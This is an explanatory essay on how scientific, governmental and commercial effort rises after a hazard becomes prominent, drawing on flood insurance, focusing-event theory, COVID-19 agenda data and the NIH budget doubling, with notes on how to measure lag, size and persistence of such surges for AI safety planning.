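# How Research and Policy Effort Surges After a Technology or Hazard Becomes Prominent, and What This Suggests for AI Safety

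## What an effort surge is, and the cases compared

When an epidemic, an attack or a new weapon makes a danger widely known, scientists, governments and companies usually put more work into addressing it. The response may begin within weeks or take a decade, and it may fade quickly or leave behind permanent agencies and whole professions. Political scientists have studied how such events change what governments attend to, economists have studied how they change what people buy and what researchers work on, and historians have studied single episodes, such as the American reaction to the first Soviet satellite. Some people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, expect work on their problem to grow a great deal as AI becomes more prominent. Past episodes are the main evidence on how much growth to expect and of what kind.

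### Salience, effort and surges

Salience is how prominent a hazard is in the minds of the public and of decision-makers, and it follows the actual danger only loosely. Downs (1972), who described how public interest in American domestic problems rises and falls, thought that problems such as racism, poverty and malnutrition were usually far worse before the public noticed them than afterwards. Salience among decision-makers is also hard to observe. Epstein and Segal (2000) point out that scholars cannot survey the justices of the US Supreme Court about which cases matter most to them, so they use imperfect substitutes.

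Effort means the money, people and institutional work that go into a problem, not the results. A university that hires forty virologists has increased its effort even if none of them finds a vaccine. An effort surge is growth in effort well above the earlier trend after a technology or hazard becomes more prominent. The definition uses the earlier trend as a baseline because many kinds of effort grow anyway.

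Flood insurance in the United States shows a small surge from beginning to end. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, and a flood at the house does not raise it. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched records of these policies to 643 floods that led the president to declare a disaster. The total number of policies rose from about 2 million in 1980 to 5.5 million in 2007, so Gallagher measured changes relative to that trend. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with a policy jumped, peaked about 9 percent above the level otherwise expected, and then fell steadily. After nine years, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

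These households already had access to detailed flood maps and, in most places, to decades of flood records. One more flood added very little to that information, but it made the danger more prominent, and the reaction of towns that stayed dry suggests that this prominence explains much of the rise in take-up. When a dry town shared a television market with a flooded one, its take-up rose about a third as much as the flooded town's, regardless of its distance from the flood or whether the two places had similar flood histories. Local news programmes in affected markets carried three times as many flood stories as usual.

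Two further terms describe how a surge unfolds over time. The lag is the time from the salience event to a stated level of effort, such as the first dedicated appropriation (money a legislature votes for that purpose). The level has to be stated because a first grant and a fully staffed institute may be ten years apart, and either could be called "the response". Persistence is the share of peak effort that remains after a stated number of years. In the flood case, all the extra effort is gone within a decade, and perhaps sooner. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) used improved estimates of voluntary take-up and found a rise of 7 percent in the year after a disaster declaration, with nothing left after five years. The reaction was substantially larger where there had also been a flood the year before, so a second event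 soon after the first has a larger effect than the first alone would suggest.

Government activity seems to fall back less far. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. Activity then declined, but in the five areas they cite, including defence and welfare, it stayed on average 66 percent above its level before the peak. They argue that the first wave of interest produces programmes and agencies that persist after the public turns to other things, because their staff and clients have something to lose.

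The 66 percent figure should be read with care, because housing also peaked in the 1940s and, in Peters and Hogwood's table, was about as active before the peak as after. A count of reorganisations is also a poor guide to money or staff, since an office can move between departments and keep doing the same work. The contrast with the homeowners is still plausible, because a household must decide every year to renew its insurance policy, whereas an agency continues until someone abolishes it.

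### Neglectedness

Neglectedness, a term from philanthropy, is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looks for opportunities that "receive little support relative to their importance". 80,000 Hours' career guide *How to choose which world problem to focus on* describes neglectedness more simply, in terms of how many people and resources a problem already has.

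The two versions of neglectedness can differ after a surge. A problem becomes less neglected by head count whenever more people work on it, but it may not become less neglected relative to its importance, because the event that brought the new people in may also have shown that the hazard was larger than anyone had thought. The usual reason for preferring neglected problems is that researchers take the easiest and most valuable work first, so each additional researcher achieves less than the one before. That is often true, though a very small field may gain more from its tenth member than from its second if it takes ten people to run a laboratory.

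This matters to anyone choosing what to work on now, because a year of work tends to achieve less when it adds to a large total. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) argues that the relevant total includes everything others will do before the solution is needed. Early workers can also set a field's direction and recruit later workers, but Toby Ord warns in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that they run a greater risk of working on the wrong thing.

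### Four questions about a surge

How soon effort rose, how much it rose, what it was aimed at, and whether it reduced harm are separate questions, and a surge can do well on one and badly on another. A legislature that approves funding within three months of a disaster has responded soon, but it may have approved very little or funded the wrong work, and the money may not have saved anyone. People who call a past surge a success or a failure often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

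The homeowners responded within about a year, and the rise was modest. Insurance pays for repairs but doesn't keep water out of a house. In the dry towns, people bought extra policies where they received the same broadcasts as a flooded town, whether or not they shared its risk. It is less clear whether the surge reduced harm. Most researchers think too few Americans have flood cover, which would make even a temporary rise useful, and Gallagher leans towards that view. But most policies cost 30 to 40 percent more than their expected payouts, and some people who bought one after watching someone else's flood may have bought more cover than they needed.

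The aim of a research surge depends on decisions that people often make in a hurry. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, treat speed as a paramount objective of research policy in a crisis, which can require different methods from those used in ordinary times. They examine trade-offs such as whether priorities should come from the top or from researchers, and whether to concentrate funding or spread it. The same sum could fund very different work, depending on whether it goes to one programme with a deadline or to several hundred investigators following their own ideas.

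Reduced harm is the hardest of the four to establish. If Downs is right that conditions are usually worse before the public takes notice, then harm will often be lower after a surge than before it, even if the surge achieved nothing. With a slow disease, a surge can wrongly appear to be failing. People infected years earlier keep dying while research expands, so a rising death toll does not prove that the research is failing. Judging the effect in either case requires a comparison with what would have happened without the extra effort, which nobody observes. For a hazard that has never occurred, such as a full-scale nuclear war, there is also no past harm to count.

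### Why scientists, governments and companies move at different speeds

Scientific effort is research and the training of people to do it. Governmental effort covers laws, agencies, regulation and public spending on protection. Commercial effort covers the products, services and internal precautions that companies pay for. These categories overlap because governments fund much of science and buy much of what companies make.

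Scientists can move quickly when their existing skills and equipment suit the new problem. Moving existing researchers or firms to a new problem, rather than training or founding new ones, is called redeployment. A virologist can take up a new virus in weeks, while a student needs years to become a virologist. Some research is also slow because each stage must be complete before the next begins, which more money does not change. The Global Priorities Project essay calls this serial depth. Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other he discussed, and noted that the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. Serial depth may therefore explain only part of a long delay.

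A president can sign an order on the day of an attack, but new funding generally has to wait for a budget, and a new agency for a law. Both are easier to obtain during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.

Companies act when they expect someone to pay. They can act almost immediately if they already have a suitable product and the people at risk are their customers. If the people at risk are not their customers, companies may do little until a regulator requires them to act or a government offers to buy a product.

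A quick response may also depend on slower work of a different kind. For most of the twentieth century, Americans could not buy flood insurance. Private insurers lacked accurate information about flood risk, and many doubted that homeowners would pay a fair price. The federal government created a national programme in 1968, the Army Corps of Engineers drew detailed maps, and private companies now sell the policies at federal rates. Homeowners in Gallagher's data could react within a year because all of this was already in place. Homeowners flooded in 1950 might have been just as alarmed, but they could not have bought a policy.

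### The eight cases

| Case | Event and date | Effort that followed |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | In June 1981 US health officials reported a rare pneumonia in five young men in Los Angeles | Government-funded medical research, under pressure from activists |
| COVID-19 | On 31 December 2019 health authorities in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases | Scientists and drug companies switched from other work to the new virus |
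| Nuclear weapons | In August 1945 the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Government weapons programmes, and later a profession of strategists and arms-control specialists |
| Climate change | In June 1988, during a hot American summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun | Scientific research first, government policy later |
| Sputnik | On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite | US government money for space, defence research and science education |
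| September 11 attacks | On 11 September 2001 hijackers attacked New York and Washington; letters containing anthrax followed within weeks | Government spending on security and on defence against biological weapons |
| Cybersecurity | No single event; the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in November 1988, was an early incident in a long series | Gradual growth in companies and government |
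| Human genome programme | In October 1990 the US government formally began the Human Genome Project | Government-funded science, with a share of the budget for ethical, legal and social questions |

The table includes only cases that became prominent and drew effort. It omits hazards that killed many people without attracting much notice, and scares that passed without a response. The cases are therefore better evidence of how surges unfold than of how often prominence produces one. They are also heavily American, so the US Congress and its yearly budget play a larger part than they would in a wider sample.

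The triggers have little in common. AIDS and COVID-19 were already making people ill when officials first reported them. Sputnik hurt nobody, but it alarmed Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead across an ocean. No disaster prompted the genome programme, and its ethical questions became pressing because a government had decided to fund the science. After nuclear weapons appeared, much of the effort went into building more of them, so "effort on nuclear weapons" can mean either developing the weapons or reducing the danger they pose.

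The starting dates are less certain than a table makes them look. A column in the Los Angeles Times (1995) also used the hot summer of 1988 as a starting point, but for the second cycle of American attention to the environment, after a first that began with Earth Day in 1970. Scientists had been studying the warming effect of carbon dioxide for decades by 1988, so that year is when the issue became more prominent, not when research began. The starting point is even more open to choice in cybersecurity, where a lag measured from the Morris worm will be many years longer than one measured from a later attack.

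## How an event puts a hazard on the policy agenda

Legislators can seriously consider only a few problems at once, and political scientists call these problems the agenda. Specialists can worry about a hazard for decades before a disaster puts it on the agenda within days. Much of the research on how this happens starts from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon.

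### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon built on an older account of organisations, the "garbage can" model. In that model, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises it, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. A ministry may favour a solution for years before it finds a problem to apply it to. Kingdon organised this process into three streams that run at the same time.

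The problem stream contains the conditions that officials might decide to act on. Officials learn about these through indicators (statistics such as case counts) and feedback on existing programmes. Kingdon thought a problem usually needs a further push from what he called a focusing event: a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or something that happens to a policymaker personally. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists draft and revise whether or not anyone in power is interested. The politics stream covers which party governs, what interest groups want and what elected officials think the public mood is.

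Policy changes when the three streams meet, and someone has to work deliberately to bring them together. This person, called a policy entrepreneur, promotes a proposal or idea and presents it as the solution when a problem becomes prominent. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues claim in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that the streams could not join without such people. The entrepreneur has to act while the policy window is open, but attention soon moves to other problems, and most windows close before anything passes. A proposal therefore usually has to exist before the event, since writing one and building support for it can take longer than the window lasts.

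The American law on oil spills fits this account well. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska. Legislation on cleaning up spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years, and Birkland (1997) argues in *After Disaster* that public outrage at the visible damage ended the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. In Kingdon's terms, the spill made the problem prominent and changed the politics, while the policy stream had contained proposals for years. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to a political arena that was already polarised.

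### Birkland's definition, and the word "potential"

Kingdon's focusing event was a loose idea that could include a senator's own illness. Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, narrowed it so that researchers could count events and compare them. By his 1997 definition, a potential focusing event meets these conditions:

- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm could come later.
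- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

A plane crash meets all five conditions. A slow rise in deaths from a chronic disease meets the condition about harm but perhaps none of the others. A near miss can qualify, because it can reveal a danger without hurting anyone. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), suddenness is also politically useful to officials, who can blame chance instead of their own neglect if they can say that nobody foresaw the event.

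Birkland uses the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can know beforehand how strongly an event will concentrate attention. Many disasters bring some bad press and little else. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers used "focusing event" only for events that had changed the agenda, it would be true by definition that focusing events change agendas. With the broader term, they can collect every large earthquake or oil spill, including those that didn't change the agenda, and look for what the influential ones had in common.

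Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most of the events it covers changed the dominant issues in their policy area. But changing what specialists and committees talk about is much easier than changing policy, and what happened next varied with the type of event and how the people working on the hazard had organised themselves.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

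Birkland's clearest comparison is between earthquakes and hurricanes. In a 2005 lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, he matched American earthquake laws to the earthquakes that prompted them. After the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, California required safer school buildings. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, it passed laws on hospitals, fault-zone mapping and instruments to record strong shaking, and set up a Seismic Safety Commission. Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977, but did not create a similar one for wind until 2004. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as these earthquakes.

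Seismologists and structural engineers were organised, and they pressed for a national earthquake programme even when no disaster was in the news. Seismologists had founded their American society in 1906, and structural engineering had matured as a discipline from the 1930s. The professional community for hurricanes was small and had little influence on policy. Testimony to Congress reflected this difference. At hearings about a specific disaster, witnesses on both hazards talked mainly about relief. At other hearings, earthquake witnesses talked about the national damage-reduction programme, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief.

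This is good evidence that an organised community keeps prevention under discussion between disasters. It is weaker evidence that the community caused the laws, because Birkland lists several other differences between earthquakes and hurricanes. Earthquakes come without warning, which makes people dread them more, whereas people can prepare for a hurricane or leave. Large earthquakes have struck California repeatedly, while large hurricanes are fewer and more scattered. Engineers can make buildings resist shaking, but much of the protection against hurricanes depends on unpopular limits on where people may build. Some of these differences may explain both the community and the laws, and two hazards are too few to separate their effects from the community's.

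### What the theories imply about persistence

Birkland thought an event could permanently change institutions, but the economist Anthony Downs expected less. His *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Dramatic events then alarm the public, which also becomes confident that a solution is close. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would take money and require giving up arrangements that benefit many of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people like driving. In the fourth, some people become discouraged, others avoid the subject because it threatens them, others get bored, and a newer issue takes over. In the last stage, interest in the problem stays low and occasional for a long time.

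Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. These problems generally hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, and arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also not exciting enough to hold an audience. He expected the programmes created during the alarm to almost always outlast it, so that a problem gets more attention and effort after the cycle than before.

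How much survives may depend on whether people realise the cost before or after the government acts, which Peters and Hogwood observe that Downs never made clear. If they realise it before, the proposal may fail. If a law has already passed, the new programmes are in place before people lose interest. On this reading, a short lag between the event and the first law makes lasting effort more likely, even if the law is poor.

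Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of "punctuated equilibrium" implies still more persistence. They argue that most of the time, a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups handles an issue, shares a view of it and makes only marginal changes. When the issue attracts wide attention, outside politicians and institutions get involved, often with a different view of the problem, and policy can change abruptly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, which includes a review of the theory by Jim True, Jones and Baumgartner, describes in its introduction a jump from one stable level of output to another that is much higher or lower.

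The theories imply different things about the years after a surge. In Downs's cycle, public interest falls a long way, but effort settles above its old level. Under punctuated equilibrium, effort that jumps upwards should stay near the new level until something else disrupts it. Birkland's account allows for lasting change but does not predict it, and his examples include the oil spill law and the changes to aviation security after 2001. Kingdon's model explains how proposals get adopted but implies little about whether effort lasts, which would depend on what passed while the window was open.

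Peters and Hogwood's count of reorganisations is compatible with both Downs's theory and punctuated equilibrium. The two theories differ on the level at which effort settles, which the count does not measure. Long series of budgets or staff numbers would be a better test.

### COVID-19 as a test of the definition

During 2020, many commentators and academics called the COVID-19 pandemic a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked whether it was one. For each quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, they counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine influenza and Ebola in New York Times stories and in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say on the floor of Congress. They estimated how the counts varied with the number of cases worldwide.

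They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than simple chance would produce. It models the logarithm of the expected count:

log(expected count) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is the number of cases in one outbreak or group of outbreaks, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), and each b is an estimated coefficient. One more standard deviation of cases multiplies the expected count by e to the power b. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets, and the multipliers they imply.

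| Outbreak | Congressional Record | Multiplier | New York Times | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.706 (0.160) | 2.0 | 3.394 (0.743) | 29.8 |
| SARS | 0.160 (0.094) | 1.2 | 0.317 (0.144) | 1.4 |
| Ebola, 2014 epidemic | 0.119 (0.092) | 1.1 | 0.394 (0.170) | 1.5 |
| Ebola, other outbreaks | 0.052 (0.093) | 1.1 | 0.004 (0.134) | 1.0 |
| Avian influenza | 0.318 (0.118) | 1.4 | 0.146 (0.169) | 1.2 |
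| Swine influenza | 0.145 (0.107) | 1.2 | 0.281 (0.179) | 1.3 |

DeLeo and colleagues describe the COVID-19 effects as increases of almost 70 percent in Congress and more than 300 percent in the newspaper. These figures treat the model's coefficients as percentages, which is only accurate when coefficients are small. The model implies a doubling in Congress and a roughly thirtyfold increase in the newspaper. The newspaper estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error is compatible with increases from sevenfold to well over a hundredfold, and the authors warn that they had only nine months of COVID-19 data.

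Comparisons between the diseases also need care, because a standard deviation was about 1.7 million cases for COVID-19 and about eight for avian influenza. Each case of avian influenza was associated with far more talk in Congress than each case of COVID-19. Avian influenza had killed few people, but officials feared that it would mutate and spread easily between humans. Congress seems to have responded to the harm the disease might do, and the slow growth in cases left time to prepare, for example by revisiting the liability laws for vaccine makers.

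COVID-19 dominated the agenda, yet DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it was not a classic focusing event. It was rare and harmful, and it revealed further harm to come. But it was not sudden for the United States, where the first case came on 20 January 2020, nearly three weeks after China reported the outbreak, and the first known community spread came in late February. The harm was also not confined to one area or community. DeLeo and colleagues also argue that officials knew about the outbreak before the public did. Part of their evidence is weak, since the New York Times ran its first story only six days after the Chinese report. The timing of widespread coverage is better evidence, because it began in February and March, well after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had organised its response on 7 January.

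One proposal places events and indicators on a continuum instead of in separate categories. Where an outbreak falls on it depends on how fast cases accumulate and how long the effects last. When cases rise quickly enough, the public and policymakers treat the whole outbreak as a single event. A long crisis can also open several successive policy windows. Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, and the first, worth $8.3 billion, took two days from introduction to signature.

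### Can the theory predict anything?

COVID-19 took over the agenda despite failing several of the definition's conditions, while many disasters that meet all of them change very little. Meeting the definition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large effect. Researchers also disagree on how to apply it, and *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the pandemic a prime example of a focusing event. That study used Google searches to measure public interest in eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower in the two later groups. With only six storms in each group, differences between the storms may explain some of the drop, but the result fits Birkland's point that nobody can predict an event's focal power from its type.

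Kingdon's model has a similar weakness. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, writes that it is popular because its metaphor fits almost any case, and that most scholars apply it superficially. Once a law has passed, it is easy to find a problem, a proposal, a favourable moment and a person who pushed for it, so scholars who use the model this way only label what happened.

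The theory can still support a conditional forecast if someone checks the streams in advance. By 1988, Congress had argued over oil spill legislation for more than a decade. Nobody could have known that a tanker would run aground the next year, but it would have been reasonable to expect that, after a bad enough spill, Congress would pass something close to what it had already discussed. The theory is more useful for predicting what a government would do after an event than for predicting when the event will come or how much attention it will get.

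One reply to the charge of poor prediction is that single events are the wrong thing to study. Research by Kristin O'Donovan (2017), cited by DeLeo and colleagues, found that one-off events tend not to open policy windows. Windows open as experience of the same problem accumulates, which can include experience in neighbouring places. California's history fits this pattern, as does American homeowners' stronger reaction to a second flood soon after a first. The Exxon Valdez spill fits less well, unless the fourteen years of argument before it count as accumulated experience.

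The reply also makes the theory harder to test. In his list, Birkland attributes the national earthquake programme of 1977 to several earthquakes, including one in Alaska thirteen years earlier, and two California laws of 1986 to an earthquake in Mexico City. If such loose links count, almost any earthquake law can be attributed to some earthquake. For a fair test, researchers would need to state in advance how many events should be enough to prompt a policy change, and how recent and how close those events must be.

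DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not evidence that a government has learned from a disaster, because many such laws only add money to existing institutions without examining whether their policies worked. They distinguish between adjusting a policy's tools and rethinking the problem and its causes. In 2020 Congress adjusted some of its tools, loosening the terms of its loans to small businesses after owners complained that the rules were too rigid. None of the eleven laws tried to prevent another pandemic, although DeLeo and colleagues were writing during the crisis and expected reforms later. To find out whether a government has learned, a researcher has to compare what a law changes with what the disaster revealed, rather than count laws or dollars.

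## How the lag, size and persistence of a surge are measured

Whether effort doubled after an event depends on the quantity counted, its units and the starting year. Most measurements use annual spending because governments publish their budgets, but the same arithmetic works for counts of staff or scientific papers.

### The formulas

Write E(t) for effort in year t, and E₁ and E₂ for effort at the start and end of a period of T years.

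- Lag = t* − t₀, where t₀ is the date of the event and t* is the first date on which effort reaches the stated level.
- Growth factor = E₂ / E₁.
- Doubling time = T · ln 2 / ln(E₂/E₁).
- Persistence after n years = E(peak year + n) / E(peak year).
- Excess effort = the sum, over the years after the event, of E(t) − C(t), where C(t) is the effort people would have made without the event.

The doubling-time formula assumes a constant growth rate, so E(t) = E₁ · (E₂/E₁)^(t/T), where t is the time since the start of the period. Setting E(t) equal to 2E₁ and taking logarithms to solve for t gives the formula.

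The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. This is growth by a factor of 1.93, with a doubling time of 5.3 years. But research also became more expensive. Freeman and Van Reenen (2008), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, used a price index for biomedical research and put the real increase at 66 percent, which lengthens the doubling time to 6.8 years. They describe this as about 12 percent a year, though 66 percent over five years is a compound rate of 10.7 percent a year.

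By 2007, NIH spending had fallen 6.6 percent below its 2004 peak after adjustment for consumer prices, or 10.9 percent after adjustment for biomedical research prices, so persistence after three years was 93 or 89 percent. Freeman and Van Reenen write that the fall "largely undid" the increase. That is too strong if spending is compared with its 1998 level, because it was still nearly 50 percent higher in real terms in 2007. The statement is easier to defend if spending is compared with a rising trend, because steady real growth of 4.5 percent a year from 1998 would have brought the budget to about the same level by 2007. If the budget would have grown at that rate anyway, no excess effort was left in 2007, even though persistence was about 90 percent.

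### New money and relabelled money

In the late 1980s the US government combined the climate and earth-science research of seven agencies into one Global Change Research Program. The National Research Council's *Our Changing Planet* (1988) lists the program's budget as $133.9 million for fiscal 1989, which began in October 1988, and the request for fiscal 1990 as $190.5 million, 42 percent more.

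The request for the US Geological Survey rose by 94 percent, while the request for the National Science Foundation rose by 36 percent. In dollars, the Foundation's increase was larger, at $14.3 million compared with $5.0 million for the Survey. Because a percentage divides the increase by the starting value, a small increase from a small base can look like rapid growth, and an increase from zero has no percentage. Dedicated effort on a newly prominent hazard usually starts small, so percentages from the first years mean little without the underlying amounts.

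The $133.9 million covered only research focused specifically on global change. It left out programmes with other main purposes, such as weather satellites and NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, although the planners expected to add some of these over the next several years. Pennisi, in *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research*, reported that the government would spend $664 million in fiscal 1990, nearly five times the 1989 figure. She attributed most of the increase to a broader definition, since NASA had moved almost $500 million of its work into the programme.

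Subtracting the full $500 million leaves $164 million, about a fifth more than in 1989, but this result is very sensitive to the rounding in "almost $500 million". Pennisi's *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF* describes the next year's request, which allows a closer estimate. NASA was to receive $661 million, an increase of $172 million, so its 1990 share must have been $489 million. By then the 1990 total was $659 million.

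| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 1989 | Fiscal 1990 | Fiscal 1991 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 14.5 | 489 | 661 |
| Other six agencies | 119.4 | 170 | 373 |
| Total | 133.9 | 659 | 1,034 |

The other six agencies' combined total grew by 42 percent in 1990, to almost exactly the sum in the original request. If NASA's original programme also received the amount requested, the overall total under the old definition was about $191 million, a rise of 43 percent. This is probably a better estimate of the rise than a fifth, although some of the other agencies' growth may also have come from relabelling. The two estimates imply amounts of newly counted NASA work that differ by only about $30 million.

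Applying the new definition to both years also removes the effect of the relabelling. If NASA's newly counted work cost about the same in 1989 as in 1990, the broad total rose from about $600 million to $659 million, or 10 percent. The increase is $58 million under either definition, but the percentage growth is four times as high under the narrow one.

Robert Corell, vice chairman of the committee that planned the programme, told Pennisi that the whole $375 million increase in the 1991 request was new money. The request would raise the total by 57 percent, far less than the nearly fivefold rise before it, but would add about six and a half times as much new money as the previous year. Corell had an interest in presenting the plan well, and Congress could still have cut the request.

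Relabelling also shortens the measured lag. The programme crossed a threshold of $500 million in fiscal 1990, but without the relabelled work it could not have crossed it before 1991.

### What each indicator misses

A budget figure may refer to a request, an authorisation (permission to fund a programme up to a certain level) or an appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Efforts to Double Federal Funding for Physical Sciences* describes a 2007 law whose authorisations implied doubling certain research accounts at three agencies in seven years, and a 2010 law that extended the implied doubling period to eleven years. Doubling over these periods requires annual growth of 10.4 and 6.5 percent respectively, but the authorisations do not show how much money the agencies received.

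Staff counts avoid the problem of rising prices. Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, counted full-time-equivalent researchers, so that two people working half-time made one. They chose this measure because wages are about half of research spending and few countries have a price index for research. They also thought firms were less likely to relabel staff as researchers than to relabel other expenses as research. But their count doesn't measure how good the researchers are or what they spend their time on. According to *Defensive Hiring*, an economics paper on American firms, established companies hire researchers partly to raise wage costs for potential competitors. In that case, headcount could grow faster than useful research.

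Publications appear long after the research is funded, and they measure output rather than effort. Publication counts also depend on search terms, so a chemist who adds "climate" to an abstract can have her paper counted as climate research even though her work hasn't changed. A count of authors can show whether new people are entering a field, but someone who helped with one paper counts as much as someone who works only in that field. Laws are easier to count, but a count gives a minor amendment the same weight as a law that creates an agency, and doesn't show whether anyone enforces either.

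### Estimating what would have happened anyway

An interrupted time series estimates C(t) by extending the earlier trend. In its simplest form, a researcher fits this equation:

E(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − t₀)·D(t)

D(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The first two terms describe the old trend, c is the jump at the event, and d is the change in slope. The method needs enough earlier years to establish the trend, and the global change table has only one such year. It also cannot separate the event's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new government's priorities.

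Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group instead:

Effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, and that the event did not affect the comparison group. The second assumption is often wrong. In Gallagher's study, take-up also rose, though by less, in dry towns that shared a television market with a flooded one. Using those dry towns as the comparison group would mean subtracting their rise from the flooded towns' rise, which would leave only about two-thirds of the effect.

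Movement between the groups causes the opposite error. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson studied US states' tax credits for research from 1981 to 2004. The credits increased research in the states that offered them, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. If $10 million of research moves from Ohio to Indiana, the formula subtracts Ohio's $10 million loss from Indiana's $10 million gain and gives an effect of $20 million, even though the national total has not changed. The same double counting occurs between scientific fields if researchers move into the surging field from the comparison field.

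When an event affects every field, no unaffected group remains, and difference-in-differences removes the part of the effect that all groups share. Thomson and Jensen explain that if all firms hire from one pool of researchers, a research subsidy to some firms raises pay at all of them, so comparing subsidised with unsubsidised firms shows no difference in pay. They compared countries instead, but that would not help with an event that reached every country, such as a pandemic. The only baseline available may then be the earlier trend extended past the event, and a careful researcher would report results for several plausible trends.

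### When pay absorbs the money

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, treats research spending as the number of researchers multiplied by their average wage:

E = N × w

If N cannot change, a 10 percent increase in spending produces a 10 percent pay rise and no additional research. This is a simplification because laboratories also buy equipment, but salaries account for most research spending.

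In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) tested the idea on US pay data and found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly. He concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay makes research more expensive for firms without government support, so they do less of it. Romer cites Goolsbee's results for the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11 percent relative to GDP. This raised physicists' pay by an estimated 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent.

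*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999), an account of Goolsbee's work, reports that electrical and mechanical engineers, many of whom worked on defence projects, gained from the spending, while civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers did not. This makes it less likely that a general boom in technical work explains the rise in pay.

The number of researchers does eventually respond. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural science and engineering until the mid-1980s, and 19,000 in 1995. By Romer's figures, the number going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 between 1986 and 1995, while the number going to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. So a country may expand a field faster by admitting people from abroad than by waiting for its own students, and immigration rules can affect how much work a surge produces.

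Later studies disagree about the size of the pay effect. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, found that subsidies increased business research spending by roughly 20 percent more than research employment, and took this as a sign of rising pay. Thomson and Jensen point out that firms might instead have shifted towards equipment. Higher pay might also attract better researchers, which would be a real increase in effort. In a study of 25 countries, Thomson and Jensen (2013) found that research employment responded slightly more to tax incentives than spending had in earlier studies, and saw no evidence that pay rises had seriously distorted those studies.

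These results may be compatible. Thomson and Jensen studied business researchers of all kinds, who can move between many employers and subjects. Goolsbee found the largest effects in specialities such as physics and aeronautics, where few outsiders could have done the work. A sudden surge into a narrow field looks more like Goolsbee's case, so its budget probably overstates the amount of additional research.

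Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified the significant post-war changes in research appropriations at five US agencies and found that more non-defence funding led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run. They estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports little consensus on the size of such benefits, so this range deserves less confidence than the finding that returns are positive.

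### The slump after the NIH doubling

Freeman and Van Reenen think the rapid increase in NIH funding probably achieved less than a gradual one would have. They cite evidence that publications by American biomedical laboratories kept growing after 1999 but did not accelerate much. Between 1995 and 2005, biology and medicine also received a larger share of the basic research budget without producing a larger share of American scientific articles. Paper counts do not measure quality, however, and some of the work would have appeared after 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen also say it is hard to know what slower growth would have produced.

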